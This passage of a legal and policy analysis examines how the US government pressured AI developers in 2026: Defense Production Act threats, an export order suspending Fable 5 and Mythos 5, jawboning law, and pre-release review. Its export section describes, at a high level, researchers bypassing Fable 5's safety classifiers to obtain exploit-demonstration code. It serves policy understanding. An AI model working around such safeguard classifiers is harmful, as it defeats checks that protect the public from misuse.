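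An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be the hardest to justify. The Act's text gives the government some support, since its definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have also claimed the power to make companies accept contracts for things those companies do not ordinarily produce. Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. Federal rules support his reading, because they normally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Courts may also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they are skeptical when the executive claims vast power from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. Even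 so, the government would have a stronger case than the FBI did when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, since Congress wrote this Act to compel production.

Retraining also raises the most serious free speech question. If deciding what a model will refuse is an editorial judgment, an order to remove those refusals would force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle extends. The government could answer that a model that refuses to guide a drone is failing to do a job, and that nobody would mistake the model's compliance for Anthropic's opinion. That answer seems stronger for a classified military system than for a public chatbot whose replies millions of people read.

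The Commerce Department can require a company to accept an order that the rules would otherwise let it reject. Presidents have delegated Title I authority over most goods and services to Commerce, which lets the Pentagon place ordinary priority orders. Hegseth would therefore have needed Commerce's help to override Anthropic's terms, a modest obstacle when both secretaries answer to the same president.

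### The threat of February 2026

Hegseth did not say which of these orders he intended, and when the deadline came he chose to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Rozenshtein had written on February 25, soon after Hegseth made the two threats, that they were difficult to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would imply that the country could not do without the technology of a company Hegseth was calling a risk. Lin later made the same point.

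The two claims can both be true, because a military can depend on a product and distrust the company that makes it. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which suggests some dependence. The legal problem is Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure than exclusion was reasonably available. If the Act let the Pentagon order the company to supply Claude without restrictions, he had at least one alternative to weigh; otherwise, he was threatening to use a power he lacked.

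Baker has observed that even a possible legal power can give officials enough leverage to get what they want by negotiation. Because refusing a formal order is a crime, Bullock expected that Anthropic would obey one under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it, which a judge can do within days. This protects a company less if it can carry out the order quickly. Anthropic could drop its contractual limits in an afternoon, and the Pentagon could then use the model as it liked until the judge ruled. Retraining the model would take longer, so a court would have more time to step in.

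### The reporting duty of 2023

The government had already used the Act on AI developers once. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Act's Title VII power to demand information. Companies planning or developing the most powerful models had to report to the government on their training runs, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The main threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

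The duty was far milder than Hegseth's threat. It applied to every developer above the threshold and required only a report. Companies did not have to change a model, sell it to anyone or alter a contract. Many Republicans still called it "overreach."

The reporting duty probably made the 2026 threat slightly easier to defend in court because, as Rozenshtein points out, a developer can no longer argue very convincingly that the Act does not apply to AI at all. The precedent does not help much beyond that, because a power to ask questions about a model does not imply a power to redesign it. There is also little reason to think Hegseth needed the precedent, since the Pentagon already used Title I to buy software and the 1950 wording already made the allocation power broad. The political effect is harder to assess. Republicans who had objected to mandatory reports had even more reason to object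 to compelled supply, but a White House accused of stretching the Act could now reply that the previous administration had stretched it too.

### Renewal until December 11

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived them in November through January 30, 2026. In December, a defense bill extended them to September 30, 2026.

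Congress met that deadline with a single sentence in H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and changes nothing else in the Act. Six months after Hegseth's threat, Congress had extended the power he had threatened to use by ten weeks, without adding any conditions.

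The Act's next deadline falls on the same day as the deadline for funding the government. At the end of November, Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that lawmakers expected to pass another stopgap. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) described talks in early December about a stopgap lasting until late March, but no agreement. Funding the agencies would not automatically renew the Act, so Congress would have to add a separate clause to extend it, as it did in September. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I, but in August it had no Senate counterpart.

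If Congress does not renew the act by the expiry date, Title I and the information power will lapse. A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The 2025 lapse ended within two months, but Taxpayers for Common Sense records an earlier one that ran from October 1990 through August 1991. A new lapse could therefore put AI companies beyond the reach of Title I for most of a year.

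### The steel seizure of 1952

The best-known limit on presidential power over industry comes from a case in which the president did not use the Act. In December 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the United Steelworkers announced a strike for when its members' contracts ran out at the end of the month. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed the strike. In March the board recommended a raise, but the steel companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices by more than its wartime controls allowed. On April 4 the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

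Truman had legal options. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him seek a court order delaying the strike for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, and the union had already waited longer than that. The Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property, but the government's lawyers later called the procedure too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Instead, a few hours before the strike, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman claimed this power as president and commander in chief and cited no specific statute.

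Little changed inside the mills, where Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and invited it to act, but Congress took no action. The companies sued, and in the trial court government lawyer Holmes Baldridge argued that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power. Judge David Pine ruled for the companies on April 29, an appeals court suspended the ruling, and the Supreme Court took the case within days.

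On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power in 1947. Black also wrote that the commander in chief could not take private property to stop a labor dispute at home, which he called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities." Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Truman had a duty to maintain the military's steel supply until Congress decided what to do, and cited earlier presidents who had acted before Congress did in emergencies. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

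All six justices in the majority wrote separately, and later courts have relied most on the opinion of Robert Jackson. As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, Jackson had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941, so he knew the case for presidential power well. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. When Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
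2. When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events more than on abstract theory.
3. When the action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and survives only if the Constitution gives him control of the matter regardless of Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided other ways to take over property, and Truman had not followed them.

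### What Jackson's categories mean for an AI company

An order for priority access to an existing model falls into the first category, because Title I authorizes it. To defeat it, a company would have to show that the order fell outside the statute's terms or violated a constitutional right.

Which of Jackson's categories covers an order to drop contractual limits depends on how judges read Title I. If "conditions" includes the supplier's own usage policy, Congress has authorized the order. If the Act does not address the point, the order falls into the zone of twilight, because Congress has not legislated on which limits a company may place on military AI. Jackson wrote that inaction by Congress could "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone, and the government could cite the September renewal as a sign that Congress accepted its approach. The renewal would be weak evidence, because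 Congress changed one date in a long funding bill, and a House committee had already voted 41 to 0 for the bill that would narrow Title I.

Forced retraining would fall in the third category if a court agreed with Baker that Congress deliberately limited the Act to products a company already makes. If the court found that Congress had not addressed the question, the president would again be in the twilight zone.

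The case against taking over an AI company outright is clearer. Congress included a requisition power in this Act but later let it expire, and a president who claimed it anyway would be close to Truman's position. A 1948 military conscription law still permits the government to seize a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it applies to "articles or materials" for the armed forces and may not cover a model that a company provides as a service.

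Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, but Trump's order told federal agencies what to stop using. Making a private company work for the government is much closer to what Truman did. Even so, *Youngstown* would protect an AI company less than its reputation suggests. Truman claimed he needed no statute, whereas a president using Title I would have one, so the argument would be mostly about the statute's wording.

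The steel companies also had a signed order to challenge, and the Supreme Court decided their case within eight weeks. Anthropic's lawsuits over the designation were almost nine months old in early December. Hegseth's threat to use the Act never became an order, so neither court has had to decide whether Title I applies to Claude's restrictions.

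## Restricting who may use a model: the export order of June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated instead of suing.

### How a person inside the country can count as an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technical information companies need a license to send abroad. A foreign engineer could also study a controlled design in a California laboratory and take the knowledge home. The regulations therefore treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lawyers call this a "deemed export." Citizens and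 permanent residents are exempt.

The bureau usually publishes its controls as rules for every exporter, but it can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and binds only its recipient. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

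### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

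Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

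More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration on June 14 to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, asking what evidence he had and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The company claimed the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

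On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, which by Bove's account included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's own could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time." Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* on the model's expected return, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve it. If that is right, the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic, also had a say in what the company could sell to the public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

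### How serious the flaw was

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Amazon's report lay behind this concern. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, says the shutdown came within 24 hours of the corporate complaint, which would have left Anthropic less than a day to examine the problem.

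Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in tests. It also says that in one case Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

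Anthropic also explained why a bypass need not be dangerous. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each exchange with Fable 5 and block requests that look harmful. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore get help only with these probably harmless tasks, such as routine checks of a company's own code. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category. No one testing the model had found a much worse kind of bypass that would unlock a wide range of attacks at once.

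Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and wanted its product back on the market. A security researcher who reviewed the findings gave it some support, describing them as questions that "normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute. The comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and officials may have worried about what a more persistent attacker could get out of a model with Mythos's underlying abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report, from a single source, that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. On the public evidence, the flaw looks small and a worldwide recall looks excessive, but the government has not published its own assessment.

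### A demand for more caution

This case fits the concern about state power less well than the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth wanted to be free to use Claude for things its developer thought dangerous, whereas Lutnick wanted fewer people to have a model that its own developer had described as potentially dangerous. Governments have an ordinary duty to keep hacking tools away from hostile states, and the order gave officials no new means of watching or coercing their own citizens. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security worry but may also have been misguided or disproportionate.

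Anthropic had also helped make the case for intervention. In April it withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's capabilities. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of advanced models (Hendrix 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He also wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that the company bears some responsibility for the government's overreaction because officials had listened to its warnings.

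The order's method may have been unsafe even if its purpose was good. Amodei had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but Lutnick acted by private letter, without published criteria, against a company that was suing the same administration. Even a writer who had backed earlier attempts to regulate AI argued, in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, that the order did not improve safety and relied on the least accountable power available.

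The evidence of a political motive is mixed. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. But Axios reported that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped calm the dispute. The controls also lasted only 18 days, and an administration that wanted to punish the company could have kept them much longer.

### What changed before the order was lifted

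Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it works in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also announced four commitments to the government. It says these combine existing work with new proposals, but does not say which is which. The table separates the two as far as the public accounts allow.

| Change | In place before June 12 | Added by June 30 | Probable effect on safety |
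|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Classifiers that already blocked many harmless requests | Blocking of the reported technique | Small gain, with more false alarms in routine coding |
| Government access before release | Nearly two years of joint testing, including tests of Fable 5 | Earlier and wider access for officials, who may test the safeguards too, with Anthropic staff to help | Useful if testers find flaws before the public does |
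| Information sharing | Cooperation on the June 2 executive order, which planned a clearinghouse for software flaws | Prompt notice of serious bypasses; threat reports before publication | Useful, since officials and the company had disagreed about a bypass |
| Joint research | Collaboration on testing and evaluation | Dedicated teams and computing power for government work | Unclear, because Anthropic gave no amounts |
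| Common industry standard | Amodei's call for mandatory testing | Work on a voluntary standard with officials and competitors | Depends on whether other developers adopt it |

The new classifier is the clearest example of a change the order compelled. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had declined to make a fix before the order. Afterward, it still maintained that the behavior was harmless. Without the order, Anthropic might have closed the gap eventually, since developers update classifiers all the time, but it would hardly have done so in two weeks with its best product switched off. The new classifier also blocks some harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers found the old safeguards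 that strong, the recall is harder to justify.

The commitments are more ambiguous. Anthropic already gave the government early access and favored outside testing, so officials did not have to force it to adopt these basic practices. But the order probably affected how much it offered and how soon. Lutnick cited the company's promise of cooperation when he loosened the controls on June 26, which makes the promise look like part of a bargain. Bove points to another incentive, which is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would not like a company whose main product the government could switch off.

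The two sides also described the bargain differently. Anthropic wrote of a "shared, voluntary" standard for the industry. Lutnick wrote in his June 30 letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", including for future models. Officials could read this as a promise to consult them before every major launch. Commerce may have gained a lasting say in when the public gets new models, though it did not change what Claude refuses to do for the government, which was the Pentagon's complaint.

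Separately, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scores how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. If both sides had accepted such a scale in early June, they could at least have argued about the same facts.

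### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia.

The case for the order is strongest for model weights, which Rozenshtein regards as the actual technology. Anyone who obtains them can run a copy of the model on sufficiently powerful computers, so giving them to a foreign employee looks much like handing over a controlled design. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet and get answers from a model that stays on Anthropic's servers.

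Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

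Commerce could reply that access to a model may eventually give away some of its technology, because someone can question the model many thousands of times and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a close parallel from software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for Commerce, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled information, for example if they help someone build hacking tools. That could support a ban on those answers, but it is a weak justification for an order that also stopped a Canadian programmer from using Fable 5 to write legal software.

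The order's scope is another weakness. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. The House members also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that an is-informed letter needs no such review. That may be right for the military intelligence provision, but it does not clearly cover the emerging technology provision. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the latter before.

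No court has ruled on the order, though one might well have upheld it for the weights and struck it down for ordinary users. Anthropic never challenged it, and Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company faster results than a lawsuit. This advice is sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, Commerce can keep using a legally doubtful power without defending it in court.

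### How the government handled other releases

Anthropic has a strong complaint of unequal treatment if the reported flaw was the problem, because GPT-5.5 and other models that could find the same vulnerabilities stayed on sale. If officials were worried about the underlying model's abilities, the fairer comparison is GPT-5.6, which both OpenAI and the administration considered equal to Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026).

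Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed and said publicly that it was acting at the government's request, according to Combs' *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). The government individually approved about 20 partners for access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9, after further tests by the Commerce Department's center.

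The delays were similar, at 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 for Fable 5, but the methods differed. OpenAI received a request before launch, with no stated penalty, and never had to withdraw a product from paying customers. OpenAI's own conduct may partly explain the difference, since its talks with officials had begun before the order against Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026), a White House official insisted that OpenAI had not needed permission and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

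By September the government's role was less visible. OpenAI at first limited its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) presented this as the company's own plan. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, a level that GPT-5.6 had not reached. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated in October, mentions no export order against another developer. This is weak evidence that none was issued, because the report is mainly about Anthropic and is-informed letters are confidential.

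Commerce may not need to send another order to get developers to join the voluntary review. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could force the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" at its disposal to limit a model's distribution if they stayed out of the review.

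## Pressure without a formal order

Any developer with a release coming up would have taken note of Kessler's remark to Congress, even though it was not an order. Presidents have used this kind of informal pressure, known as jawboning, on industry for decades. About ten years after Truman seized the steel mills, critics accused President Kennedy of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts if they raised prices, as Lakier (2026) recounts in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*. Unlike Truman's seizure, such a threat gives a company no signed order to challenge.

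### Why a threat can be enough

The company has to guess whether the officials would carry out their threat. Suppose that giving in would cost $50 million, while refusing carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion in sales. The expected loss from refusing is $200 million, so the company gives in, even though the officials would probably never have acted.

Lakier describes how Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed two credit card companies to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified ads website that he blamed for sex trafficking. He wrote to them citing federal laws that he had no power to enforce, and his office warned that he would hold a press conference about their links to trafficking. Both companies dropped Backpage. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Dart had violated the First Amendment, although the companies' executives denied that he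 had coerced them. Such a denial is weak evidence, because a company that has given in to an official has little to gain by accusing him.

Dart put his demand in a letter, which made it easier to prove. AEI, a conservative think tank, points out that jawboning often happens in private emails, phone calls and closed meetings. If an AI company gives in to private pressure, the public sees only a new policy and the company's explanation for it, and neither side has much reason to disclose the bargain.

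Officials are also allowed to argue with companies, sometimes rudely. Lakier thinks some pressure is good for democracy because it makes powerful companies respond to public concerns. Courts therefore have to distinguish persuasion from coercion.

### What the First Amendment forbids

The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to "encourage morality in youth", which sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unfit for people under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. In them, the commission thanked the firm for its cooperation, told it that the police had copies of the lists, and reminded it of the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon after each notice to ask what the firm had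 done. Silverstein stopped selling the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops. The state later conceded that several of the titles were not legally obscene.

Four New York publishers sued and won. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, and Silverstein would indeed have broken no law by ignoring it. The Court looked at how the notices worked in practice and concluded that Silverstein's compliance was "not voluntary." It also thought the informal system was more dangerous to free speech than prosecution, because a prosecutor has to prove at trial that a book is obscene before anyone is punished for selling it.

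The Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, was investigating insurance policies offered to members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), at least one of which illegally covered intentional crimes. The NRA alleged that after a school shooting in February 2018, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent banks and insurers letters about the "reputational risks" of dealing with such groups. Lloyd's and two other firms later admitted breaking insurance law, paid fines, and agreed not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance programs, even lawful ones.

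All nine justices held that the NRA had a plausible case. A plaintiff must allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action made in order to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that courts use as a guide:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
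- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Vullo could not defend herself simply by showing that the insurers had broken the law. The law firm Davis Polk notes the Court also agreed that pressure on intermediaries can be especially effective. An insurer cares far more about its regulator than about one customer's views on guns.

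Lakier reads the ruling as a categorical ban on using informal power to get around the First Amendment, however mild the threat and whether or not it succeeds. Some lower courts had required a threat strong enough to "overwhelm" the company. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling more cautiously, because the Court denied that it was breaking new ground and left judges to decide each case on its facts. The wording of the test supports Lakier's view that a mild threat is enough, since a judge has to ask how a reasonable person would understand the message, not whether the company could have resisted. But the judge still has to find a threat or an inducement, and a careful official can let the company infer one without stating it.

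The rule also covers only pressure aimed at speech. An official who privately pushed an AI company to stop its chatbot from criticizing the president would be acting much as the Rhode Island commission did. The rule applies less clearly to a demand that the company delay a release, sell shares to the government or allow a military use, unless the official is also punishing something the company said. Anthropic won its retaliation claim before Judge Lin on that basis.

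### Who can sue, and what they have to prove

The NRA's victory brought it no money because an appeals court granted Vullo qualified immunity in 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). This immunity protects officials from damages unless the right they violated was already clearly established. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes the court's reason, the "markedly attenuated link" between valid law enforcement against one party and another party's speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The outcome therefore offers some reassurance to officials investigating genuine violations, despite the principle the case established.

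People who ask a court to stop the pressure, instead of seeking damages, must show that it is likely to harm them in the future. In 2021 Biden administration officials pressed Facebook and other platforms to remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the messages were hostile, and White House spokespeople raised the possibility of changes to antitrust law and to the platforms' legal immunity. Two states and five social media users sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the personal stake required to bring a case, because they had not shown a substantial risk that a platform would restrict any of them in the near future because of an official's actions.

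The plaintiffs could not show that pressure from officials had caused the platforms to restrict their posts, mainly because the platforms had their own reasons to do so. Facebook had been removing false health claims since 2018, and platforms had begun restricting the plaintiffs' posts before the officials sent the messages at issue. The pressure had also largely faded by the time the last plaintiff sued. The plaintiffs replied that the platforms were still applying rules adopted under pressure, but the Court answered that platforms were free to keep those rules and that an injunction against the officials would probably not change what the platforms did. A company can therefore keep a rule it adopted under government pressure after the pressure ends, and users may then have no one to sue.

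The publishers in the Rhode Island case were also outsiders, but they had standing. The commission had listed their books by title, and a trial court had found that the notices stopped the sales. The justices also recognized that Silverstein was unlikely to sue over a few paperbacks, so if the publishers could not sue, perhaps no one would. AI users are more likely to be in the position of the social media plaintiffs. Developers constantly change their models and policies, usually for reasons unrelated to the government, and a user who loses access to something would have to prove that a particular official caused it.

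An AI company that officials threaten directly would have standing to sue, but it also has the most to lose by suing. Anthropic sued only after the government had carried out its threat, and Trump and Hegseth had posted much of the evidence themselves.

The parties to the social media case signed a settlement in March 2026. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, forbids three health and cybersecurity agencies, for ten years, from threatening five platforms to make them remove protected speech. It applies only to the plaintiffs' own posts. An agency that breaks the agreement has 15 business days to fix the problem, after which a judge can do little more than order it to retract the statement. The decree does not bind the Pentagon, the Commerce Department or the White House, and it covers no company in its role as an AI developer. The administration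 agreed to these terms a month after it threatened Anthropic.

### Government shareholdings

Since 2025 officials have also relied on agreements with companies. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of Intel's shares and became its largest shareholder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that the government paid with grant money left over from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and counts around 30 such deals across the economy. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government often takes a stake in return for money that companies were originally meant to receive without giving up any ownership.

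Intel was formally free to refuse the deal, but it risked losing the money. About two weeks earlier, President Trump demanded on Truth Social that Intel's chief executive resign, which is some public evidence of pressure. In the same month as the deal, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Had they refused, they would presumably have lost the sales, since they could not lawfully ship those chips without a license.

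Trump turned to AI developers on June 5, 2026, when he said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). About four weeks later, reports emerged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a 5 percent government stake in the company, worth about $70 billion at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September. Tom's Hardware noted that the proposal surfaced days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. The outlet also described a version covering all the leading developers, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

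The timing looks suspicious, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer seemed like a "political move" to win favor (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). But Trump had raised the idea before the delay, so the delay cannot be the whole explanation. Some supporters of the idea also want to share AI's profits with the public and have no interest in helping this administration. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund holding half the voting shares of American AI companies. David Sacks, who was wary of government stakes in general, criticized the plan (Ma, 2026).

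A 5 percent stake would not let the government outvote other shareholders, but it could change how officials treat the company, since they would be regulating and buying from a business whose profits the government shared. They might go easier on it than on its competitors, or expect more cooperation from it in return. Axios noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the AI developers, unlike Intel, had no CHIPS Act grants to convert into shares. An act of Congress would at least make the terms public.

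### Voluntary review before release

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up the review that Kessler was encouraging companies to join. It gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials help choose.

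The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. But it does not mention what happens to a company that stays out, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect that such a company might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner for other developers' models.

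These are fairly ordinary incentives, and the history of the order suggests that officials were not seeking as much as they could get. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on May 21 over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China, and the signed version cut the period to 30 days. Levi and colleagues also see continuity with 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises of safety testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release on a voluntary basis too. The order addresses a real danger, since the newest models can find and exploit software flaws much faster than defenders can fix them.

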